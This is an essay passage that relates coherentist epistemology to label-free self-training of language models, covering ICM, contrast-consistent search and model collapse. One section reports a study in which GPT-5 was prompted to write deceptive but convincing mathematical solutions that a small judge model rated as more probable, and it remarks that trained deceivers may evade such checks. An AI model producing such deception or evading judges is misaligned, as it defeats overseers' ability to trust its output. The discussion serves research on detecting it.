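Some of these new beliefs are what BonJour called cognitively spontaneous, meaning that they occur to us without inference, as when we look at a red ball and believe that it is red. His Observation Requirement was that a system must treat some kinds of spontaneous belief as reliable. Someone who really believed that Stubbs was hanged would then have trouble keeping their beliefs coherent in a library, where book after book would produce beliefs that clashed with the story. BonJour concluded that two systems might conceivably both stay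 coherent as such beliefs accumulated, but that the mere possibility was a weak objection.

Hauptli (2013) points out in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* that, by BonJour's own account, the requirement guarantees only apparent input from the world. A system could contain the belief that it receives observations without receiving any.

In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) gave up his reply for this reason, writing that the objection "recurs all over again". An invented system can include claims that its owner has spontaneous beliefs, that these have usually been right, and that the system meets the Observation Requirement. To exclude that system, we would have to know which beliefs actually occur spontaneously. BonJour had assumed that we can tell by introspection, but introspection would then be a source of justification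 other than coherence, which a coherentist cannot allow.

Labels from ICM lack even the protection that BonJour hoped for in 1985. New examples enter the search from outside, but the model supplies their labels, so no observation ever contradicts a wrong labeling. The other half of BonJour's reply, that only systems someone believes are in competition, does apply to ICM, because only labelings that the pretrained model can easily predict are likely to be selected.

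### Four claims and sixteen labelings

Wen and colleagues explain their score using four claims about harmlessness, which are a small example of alternative systems. The claims form two pairs of opposites, one about honesty and lying and the other about correct code and hacked tests.

Each claim can be true or false, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 labelings. The consistency rule for this example requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4. (If the rule said only that opposite claims cannot both be true, it would leave nine, because both claims in a pair could be false.)

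| Labeling | More harmless in the first pair | More harmless in the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Honesty | Correct code |
| Reversed | Lying | Hacking tests |
| Mixed | Honesty | Hacking tests |
| Mixed | Lying | Correct code |

The reversed labeling flips every label in the ordinary one, and each labeling applies a single standard throughout. Someone who had seen three of the reversed labels could work out the fourth. If the claims said "more harmful" instead of "more harmless", the reversed labeling would be correct, though the pairs and the consistency rule would be the same.

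The ordinary labeling scores higher only because the pretrained model has already learned the usual meaning of "harmless". With a probability of 0.9 for each label, the ordinary labeling had a mutual predictability of −0.42. If the model picks up the reversed pattern but gives each label a probability of only 0.7 because the pattern conflicts with that meaning, mutual predictability is −1.43. With a made-up word in place of "harmless", pretraining would give little advantage to either labeling, and the scores should be close.

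Even the mixed labelings are incoherent only if the concept is harmlessness. Telling the truth is often easier than making up a lie, and hacking a test can be easier than writing correct code. A model that labeled the claims by ease would choose honesty and hacking, and could do so consistently. With 1,000 pairs instead of two, 2^1,000 labelings obey the consistency rule, and many of them may follow some concept that a language model has learned.

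In practice, a model can score the ordinary labeling much higher than the reversed one. Starting ICM with eight wrong labels in effect starts it in the reversed labeling, yet on TruthfulQA the search mostly recovered. If the two labelings had scored equally well, the search would probably have stayed in the reversed one more often.

Incompatible labelings also occur in real data. Mahbub and colleagues used the same algorithm to obtain labels for two rival political parties, and only the party named in the prompt determined which set it found. The two sets contradict each other if they are read as answers to the survey questions themselves.

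### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have proved that consistency does little to narrow down the possible labelings in an older method, contrast-consistent search. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find out what a model knows without relying on what it writes. A model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, but its internal activations might still distinguish true statements from false ones.

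The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. From "Are cats mammals?" it makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations. They then subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the two groups of activations would be the final word of the text.

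A probe converts the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No". Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

Consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

Confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could get zero consistency loss by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the probabilities toward zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a total loss of 0.25.

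To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in this example, and answers "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

The training uses no correct answers. Burns and colleagues expected it to find truth anyway, because they thought few other features in a language model would have this consistency. Across five models and ten datasets, their probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct labels were right 83.7% of the time. The probes could also withstand misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

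The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "Yes". If we reverse the sign of every number in a linear probe, each output p becomes 1 − p, so the probe gives the opposite answer to every question but is exactly as consistent as before. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy under both readings and reported the higher one, and Wen and colleagues did the same when they compared the method with ICM. Calculating accuracy requires correct labels, though in principle a single reliable label would be enough to choose between a good probe and its reversed version.

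Burns and colleagues suggest that statements containing "and" could distinguish a correct labeling from its reverse without labeled examples. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. If we reverse every label, "A and B" is labeled true whenever either part is, which is how "or" should behave. Checking the labels against the rule for "and" would therefore reveal the reversal.

Logical rules for "not", "and" and "or" would still allow many incompatible labelings. If n basic claims are logically independent, we can label them true or false in any of 2^n ways and then work out the label of every statement built from them without contradiction. This is because the rules determine the labels of compound statements from those of the basic claims, but don't restrict how we label the basic claims.

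### Two theorems

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, can achieve the best possible loss.

Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. For example, h could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

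1. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
2. Either h or 1 − h is zero, so the smaller of the two is zero, and so is the confidence loss.
3. Both losses are squares and can't be negative, so a total of zero is the best possible.
4. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the letter-counting probe answers "Yes" to both with a perfect loss.

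A real probe's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss never reaches zero. The second theorem covers this case. It shows that we can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, without changing the loss.

For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues first correct a small bias in the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their version squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The correction doesn't change the confidence loss for a probe whose two outputs sum to 1.

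We can turn the original probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers. Wherever its answer differs from the chosen one, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, and we leave its other outputs unchanged.

1. The quantity inside the consistency loss was p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the replacement it is (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = 1 − p⁺ − p⁻. Only the sign has changed, so the square is the same.
2. The corrected confidence loss uses the same four numbers as before in a different order, so the smallest is the same.
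3. The averaged prediction changes from some value m to 1 − m, which reverses the answer (unless m is exactly 0.5).

With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the corrected total is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the answer is "Yes", with a score of 0.85. The replacement changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8. The total is still 0.02, but the answer becomes "No", with a score of 0.15.

We can do this separately for each question, so all 2^n possible sets of answers to n questions can achieve the same loss. This proves, for this measure of coherence, the alternative-systems objection's claim that incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent.

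### What the probes learned

The theorems don't show what a probe will learn in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant features to the prompts. They used T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the larger Chinchilla-70B. For each setting, they trained probes from 50 random starting points (seeds).

They also tried two standard statistical methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts them into clusters. A probe trained on correct labels showed how well a method could do with that information.

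One experiment tested whether unsupervised methods could tell positive movie reviews from negative ones after "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, the methods had done well on the unmodified prompts, but their accuracy now fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. So did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy, but probes trained from other random seeds did not.

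A probe that detected only "Banana" would have failed, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word and would get the same number. To keep the loss low, the probe has to respond to a combination of words, for instance by giving a high number to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". This combination has no useful meaning, but it is as consistent across each pair as truth is.

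The next experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then stated a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-tuned model required several repetitions for a similar result. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion at all, and could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

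To avoid such an obvious verbal cue, they then left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half of the texts were about companies. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she opposed capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they remained accurate on other topics.

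This is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears, because the texts in each contrast pair ended with what "Alice says", and a probe that detected whether that statement was true would also track Alice's answer. But the ambiguity is still a problem, because someone who wanted the real topic and someone who wanted Alice's answer would train their probes with the same loss on the same texts, and the random seed would determine which of them got the right probe.

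These failures did not occur in every setting. On the topic task, principal component analysis and k-means mostly ignored "Banana" and "Shed" and usually gave the true topic even when Alice disliked companies. The instruction-tuned model was less affected by the added words than the others and was accurate on the texts about companies with or without Alice's politics. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, so the information was still in the activations even when the unsupervised methods picked out something else.

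### Which of the possible probes gets learned

Defenders of contrast-consistent search can object that a theorem about possible probes is weak evidence about the probes that training actually produces. A linear probe cannot change its answer to each question independently, and the activations may not contain anything like a letter count in a form the probe could use. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems don't establish which probe the training will find. That depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and they grant that the feature the probe detects could be knowledge.

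The objection is correct, but accepting it means giving up the original argument for the method. Burns and colleagues expected in advance that the method would find truth, because they thought few other features would be consistent. If consistency does not favor truth, the case for the method depends on whether training tends to find truth anyway, and we can learn that only from experiments.

The experiments suggest that the consistency loss contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of their accuracy would. They also cite Scott Emmons, who calculated from Burns and colleagues' results that principal component analysis, the simpler method, was 97 to 98% as effective. Apparently both methods find whatever varies most between the two texts in a contrast pair.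 Burns and colleagues observed that in ordinary data this is often whether the text is true.

Small changes to the prompt can change which features stand out. On TruthfulQA, probes for Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The pattern was less clear for the other two models. Identifying the better prompt required labels.

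Collin Burns has suggested that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them and then work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could be roughly as consistent as the model's own. A feature that tracks what a human reader would think could be just as consistent, and adding more consistency rules would not exclude it.

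Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to this problem, and it excludes many labelings that pass a consistency check. If movie reviews were labeled according to randomly chosen words that the model could not see, no label would help it predict the others. But if the words were in the prompt, the model could learn the pattern from a few examples and predict the rest. Alice's opinions would be even easier to predict, because they follow a rule that a language model readily understands. Mutual predictability therefore favors concepts that the model can pick up from labeled examples, and it can pick up many false systems of belief this way.

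### Why salience is not evidence of truth

When several labelings are equally coherent, self-training tends to select the most salient one, as it did with the poems about the sun and the political statements.

A feature's salience depends on the model and the prompt, so it can change while the correct answers stay the same. In the experiment, adding "Banana" to the end of reviews made an irrelevant feature more salient without changing whether the reviews were positive, and probes trained on correct labels could still recover the correct answers. Salience alone is therefore no reason to think that a feature represents the truth.

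The fact that a labeling stands out could become a reason to believe it if we knew that the labeling that stands out in that kind of data is usually true. We have some evidence of this for ordinary movie reviews and school arithmetic, because researchers compared the results with golden labels. Similarly, BonJour held that spontaneous beliefs deserve trust only if beliefs of that kind have a good record. He came to see that a record the system compiles about itself can be as fictional as the rest of the system. A record based on golden labels is better, but it covers only tasks that people can already label.

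We would have to assume that truth remains salient on harder tasks, and neither the coherence of the labels nor their salience supports that assumption. Schlick advised looking at where statements come from, and a pretrained model's labels do originate outside the search, in the text the model learned from.

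## Where a self-trained model gets its information about the world

The isolation objection is that coherence among beliefs gives no reason to think they match the world, since beliefs could support one another perfectly even if all of them were false. The objection applies to a single system of beliefs, without a second one to compare it with.

The complaint is that, under a pure coherence theory, a believer's eyesight plays no part in justifying her beliefs, even if she sees well and her beliefs change whenever the scene in front of her does. If she had dreamed the same beliefs, they would cohere just as well, so under the theory they would be equally justified.

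In Paul Thagard's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we sort claims into accepted and rejected. Two claims that fit together, for instance because one explains the other, should go on the same side, and two that conflict should go on opposite sides. The best sorting satisfies the most of these constraints. But if we then accept everything we had rejected and reject everything we had accepted, we satisfy exactly the same constraints. Thagard's principle of data priority favors one side by giving reports of observation some acceptability of their own. This principle also makes the theory a form of weak foundationalism.

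Language models can give coherent explanations that are factually wrong. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models adjust the settings of compilers and machine-learning systems and explain why each change should help. When the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, their success at the task exceeded the correctness of their explanations by 31 percentage points. When they could observe more, the correctness of their explanations exceeded their success by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so coherence did not indicate whether they were correct.

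ICM looks like a counterexample to the isolation objection, because it often finds correct labels without being given any.

### Coherence with the training text

Tianyi Qiu and three colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. ICM scores labels using probabilities that a network learned from a huge amount of text, so the score depends on more than how the labels relate to each other. The same search with an untrained network would also give every labeling a score, but we would have no reason to expect the highest-scoring one to be true.

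Their own coherence score adds up the answers one by one:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the answers to a list of questions, and each p is the probability the model assigns to an answer after reading the earlier questions and answers. If the model's probabilities are coherent, the total is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers, and the order of the questions doesn't matter. Real models are somewhat sensitive to order, so this is only approximately true. The best possible total is zero.

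Their example concerns which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Other on burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mayonnaise on fries** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ketchup on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Other on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Taken separately, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise for the burger (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is better for the fries by the same margin. But the probability of mustard and ketchup together is 0.175, which gives a score of −2.51. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3 and a score of −1.74, so it is the most coherent pair of answers.

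Maximizing coherence gives the best chance of getting every answer right, but it doesn't always give the most correct answers on average. If the table is right, answering "mayonnaise" twice gives an average of 0.6 correct answers out of two, while answering "mustard" and "ketchup" gives 0.7.

### Finding a coherent set of answers

With many questions, there are too many combinations to score. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that changes one answer at a time:

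1. Start with some answer to every question.
2. Pick a question at random.
3. Put all the other questions and their current answers into the prompt, and have the model answer the chosen question again.
4. Replace the old answer with the new one, and return to step 2.

Suppose the search starts with mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, and picks the burger. When the fries have ketchup, mustard and "other" each have a probability of 0.5 for the burger, and mayonnaise has a probability of zero. With exact zeros in the table, the search could never reach the most coherent pair from here, so the original example replaces each zero with a tiny probability. If that probability is 0.001, step 3 produces mayonnaise about once in 350 attempts.

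In the long run, the search spends more time on more coherent sets of answers. A setting called β controls how strongly it favors them, by raising each probability to the power β and rescaling. If the search runs long enough, it spends 30% of its time on mayonnaise for both when β is 1, and about 98% when β is 10. But when β is 10, the one-in-350 step that leads to that answer becomes so improbable that it would practically never happen. The theorem that guarantees the long-run result therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer in any reasonable time.

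Several methods of self-training are related to this procedure. In debate, one copy of a model argues for a claim and another against it, and each revises its argument after reading the other's. This is Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?". The equivalence covers only the exchange of arguments, and the most coherent pair of arguments doesn't by itself show which side is right.

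Simple bootstrapping answers the questions in sequence, with all the earlier answers in the prompt, and never revisits them. It gives the same results as Gibbs sampling when β is 1 and approximately the same when β is close to 1. ICM conditions each answer on all the others, while χ conditions each answer only on the earlier ones. The two scores should favor similar labelings when the prompt has so many examples that adding more hardly changes the model's predictions.

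### A guarantee and its limits

The main theorem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* covers the case where people have labeled N questions correctly and left others unlabeled. Many sets of answers agree with the N labels but differ on the rest. A standard way to choose among them is to pick the set that maximizes accuracy on the labeled questions minus a penalty for complexity. The penalty grows with the number of bits needed to describe the answers, −log₂ P(answers), where P is a prior, a probability distribution chosen in advance. If P comes from a language model, the number of bits is the coherence score with its sign reversed.

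Theorem 5.5 is about which prior to use. Leaving out terms that become negligible, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) · (H[Q] + KL[Q‖P])

where L = log₂(1/δ). Q is any distribution over sets of answers, and E_Q[accuracy] is the average accuracy of sets drawn from it. H[Q] measures how spread out Q is, and KL[Q‖P] measures how badly P approximates Q, with zero for a perfect match. (The published statement has the opposite sign in front of H[Q], but the proof gives this one, and H[Q] doesn't depend on the prior anyway.)

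Let Q be the distribution that the correct answers come from. The guaranteed accuracy is highest when P is as close to Q as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to Q because it has learned from the most data, so coherence under a pretrained model is the best penalty to use.

The paper acknowledges that a method that maximizes a lower bound on accuracy is not necessarily the most accurate, especially in typical cases, because the bound describes the worst case. It also does not compare coherence with other penalties in experiments.

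The bound can also be very loose, because it holds only if L is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. Suppose the prior gives each of 100 correct answers a probability of 0.9, so describing them takes about 15 bits. If "much larger" means ten times as large, L is 150 and the first penalty is √(300/N). Even with 300 labels, three times the number of questions, that penalty is 1, so the bound guarantees no accuracy above zero.

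A more basic difficulty is that the theorem needs labels, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model has already absorbed something like labeled examples from its training text. By the laws of probability,

log P(new answers | old text) = log P(new answers and old text) − log P(old text)

The old text is fixed, so the highest-scoring new answers are those that form the most coherent whole with it. If this is right, the system whose coherence matters includes everything the model learned in pretraining, and the new answers are a small addition.

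They also conjecture that maximizing coherence alone, the case most relevant to label-free training, is equivalent to maximizing accuracy minus the penalty, provided the number of unlabeled questions is well chosen. The argument is heuristic and relies on two approximations they don't prove, one of which is that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors.

The theory also assumes that the process that produced the training text produces correct answers. Where people often write something false, a model can match the text closely and still be far from the truth.

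Qiu and colleagues consider the worry that their method would settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They answer that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so start with low scores. Their condition for success is that the true set of answers be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. This condition seems too weak, because a search for the most coherent set will miss the true one if any false set scores higher. They leave open whether the pretrained model's knowledge is enough to single out one best system.

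### What the experiments found

The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model with some prior training as an assistant, on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, a quarter of the current answers went into the prompt, and the model answered the other questions again. Over 100 runs of 100 questions each, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. When 85% of the answers went into the prompt and the model revised the other 15% each round, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points.

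The paper also reports a peak of 45.9%, but this is the average of each run's best round, which can't be identified without the correct answers. A second set of runs tested the model on 200 problems that never appeared in the prompts, and accuracy on these rose from 30.5% to 38.1%. On the problems in the prompts, the second set ended at 44.9% and the first at 35.6%, although the paper describes the setup as the same.

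The gains fit the idea that self-training draws out existing ability. Meta, the model's developer, reports that it scores 44.4% on GSM8K, though with different prompts, so the procedure may only have brought the model closer to what it can already do when prompted well. The study also lacked a comparison with prompts containing randomly chosen answers, which had produced much of the gain in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

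In early runs, the model sometimes fell into a narrow range of responses when it was given only its latest answers, a failure known as mode collapse. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing each new answer, with equal probability, from the model with the latest answers in its prompt or from the model with only its starting prompt. This keeps pulling the search back toward the answers the model would give without its recent output.

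A smaller demonstration shows what the search can produce when that pull is too weak. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked about photosynthesis, the model wrote of "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, and presumably easier to predict from one another, but they contained no more information about plants. Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup in which the effect was clearest.

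In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote two sets of solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, one honest and the other meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model used as the judge, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. The researchers then subtracted the log probabilities of the individual solutions from the coherence of each group. The difference measures how much the solutions support one another, and it was higher for the honest solutions. ICM omits this subtraction.

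Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution fits badly with other work on the same topic because it has to avoid true statements that would expose it. They go too far in equating plausibility across many related questions with truthfulness, since a sufficiently thorough fairy tale would also be plausible across them. Their comparison was also a fairly easy test, because they measured the probability the judge assigned to each text rather than its verdict on whether the solution was correct. The deception came from a prompt, so a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to catch.

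In their last comparison, Qiu and colleagues used pretrained, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 as priors to score the coherence of research answers from eight other models. They then checked whether the models with higher scores also ranked higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Small priors of all three kinds did about equally well. As the priors grew, the match between scores and rankings improved most for the pretrained version and least for the chat version. This is consistent with the theory, under which pretrained models make better priors, but eight models is a small sample, and votes on LMArena measure what people like as well as what is true.

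After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural to human readers even when it still scored well on benchmarks. The paper warns in particular against using many unlabeled questions from an area that pretraining barely covered, where the damage to accuracy could be arbitrarily large. Its remedies are to stop early, use fewer questions or lower β. But deciding when to stop requires a measure of accuracy or readability other than coherence.

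### What a model can learn from its own output

If the information comes from pretraining, repeated self-training should eventually run out of things to extract. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make this precise with the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let X be the facts about a task, Zₜ the model after t rounds, and Dₜ the data it generates. If the next model learns only from Dₜ, then

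I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

where I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. Everything the new model has learned about the facts passed through the old one.

Suppose a model is right about a yes-or-no fact with probability 0.9, where both answers were equally likely beforehand. Its opinion carries 0.53 bits of information about the fact. If its successor copies that opinion with a 5% chance of error, the successor is right with probability 0.86 and has 0.42 bits. Asking the first model a thousand times would remove the copying errors, but the successor would still learn only the first model's opinion.

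A model that gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question still has complete information about the answers, and reversing its labels would make it perfectly accurate. Self-training can therefore raise accuracy without adding information, so the inequality doesn't show that performance must fall. Li and colleagues, however, present declining performance as the usual result.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains one way that stored information can become more usable. A model can easily calculate how probable a given answer is, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard because there are so many possible answers. In the method the paper calls sharpening, the model generates many answers to each question and is trained on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most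 probable of 50 answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable next token at each step.

Sharpening works only if good answers are already reasonably likely to appear among the samples and the model tends to assign higher probability to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Coherence optimization extends this idea to whole sets of answers and needs similar conditions.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to the pessimistic view. The standard theory of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything that follows from what they know, but real observers have limited computing power. The program AlphaZero started with only the rules of board games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. By the standard measures it gained almost no information, which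 Finzi and colleagues think shows that the measures are incomplete. They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and show that computation can increase it.

Reasoning from what a model already knows matters a great deal in mathematics, where the answers may follow from that knowledge, but less for facts that don't follow from anything in the model's training. For example, no amount of thinking about the rules of chess will reveal who won yesterday's tournament. The math problems in GSM8K are mostly of the first kind, so success on them is weak evidence that self-training can settle questions of the second kind. AlphaZero also had an external check that ICM lacks, because the rules determined who won each game, whatever the program had predicted.

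Li and colleagues use the term external signal for inputs of this sort, which include test results, proof checkers and fixed grading rules. If S is such a signal, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

and the last term is whatever S reveals about the facts that the model doesn't already contain. They count a frozen judge as external because it doesn't change along with the model. But if the judge is only an earlier copy of the same model, it can at most restore information that later versions have lost.

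They give an example from their own work of what can happen without a fixed standard. They trained a judge to infer from a conversation what a user wanted and decide whether a reply met those wishes, then trained it again on its own earlier judgments. Each round of criticism looked reasonable on its own, but over successive rounds the judge accepted fewer and fewer of the same replies, until it rejected nearly all of them.

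*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the isolation objection directly. Three systems repeatedly tried to recover the hidden process behind some data. One learned from its own output, while the other two had independent checks. The first barely improved, and the other two finished more than 45 percentage points ahead of it in accuracy. All three remained perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so their consistency did not show which systems were learning.

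### Model collapse

A closed loop can lose information over many generations, as well as fail to gain it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models that learn from text written by earlier models and called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the output may look little like the original data.

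The simplest cause of information loss is sampling. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of a text, a random sample of a thousand words will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample won't learn the word, so the word won't appear in the text its successors train on. After enough rounds of this, only one word is left, even if every model matches the word frequencies in its training data exactly.

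Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models still learned part of the task, but they became worse at predicting real articles. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each generation, the decline was minor. As predictions of real articles worsened, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

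Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the next model did worse on real test data. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, performance stayed the same or improved.

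Their mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model explains the difference. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the original data stays in the training set, and the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded. If the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

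The protection was weaker for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the "original" children's stories, but the stories still protected the later models because they came from outside the loop and stayed fixed.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced that data relies on stable sources, but it collapses if its data can be traced, however indirectly, to an unstable source.

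Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they use the term "model collapse" differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stay bounded without shrinking. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that in the simple sampling model, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset. Total collapse is therefore almost no threat for datasets as large as those used in practice, though rare information could disappear much sooner.

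Other recent work supports the need for outside input over the long run. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical framework, self-training needs a continuing supply of fresh variety from an external source to stay stable, and that this supply is almost enough. But a stable model can still be wrong. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that the gain from each round of closed training shrinks if the rounds change the model less and less, and finds that external data can restore the gain. The proof follows almost immediately from the assumption of shrinking changes, so the result applies to real training loops only if they behave that way.

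Training models on model outputs, without new outside data, does not always make them worse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive generations of a simple kind of network can settle on a structured dataset. This would avoid collapse, but the structure could come from the way the networks learn as easily as from the world. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes models that improved at first by rewarding their own majority answers and then suddenly deteriorated.

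### Past contact with the world

ICM usually labels a dataset once, starting from a pretrained model that doesn't change during the search, so it isn't a good example of the loops that collapse. It also isn't completely closed, because people supply the questions, the proposed answers and the consistency rule, all of which can carry some information. But most of the information it uses about the correct labels must come from pretraining.

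A self-trained model is more like a believer who has stopped looking at the world and relies on memory than one who has never had any contact with it. Lewis applied his weak foundationalism to memory, writing that if memories had no credibility of their own, "no extent of congruity" among them would make them credible (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A pretrained model's judgments have some initial credibility because people who had observed the world wrote much of the text it learned from.

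ICM's labels draw on pretraining as well as coherence, so the success of label-free training does not refute the isolation objection, which concerns coherence alone. Weak foundationalists would expect the method to work where the model's individual judgments are already somewhat reliable, and to fail elsewhere. ICM's poor results on Nigerian opinions fit this expectation, since the pretraining data probably included little about them.

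The model's past contact with the world is also limited in ways that a search for coherence can't repair. Its training text leaves out whatever happened after it was written and whatever nobody thought to write down. The text contains its writers' mistakes too, and if thousands of pages copy the same error, the model receives thousands of reports that agree.

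## Agreement between sources, and majority voting as a training signal

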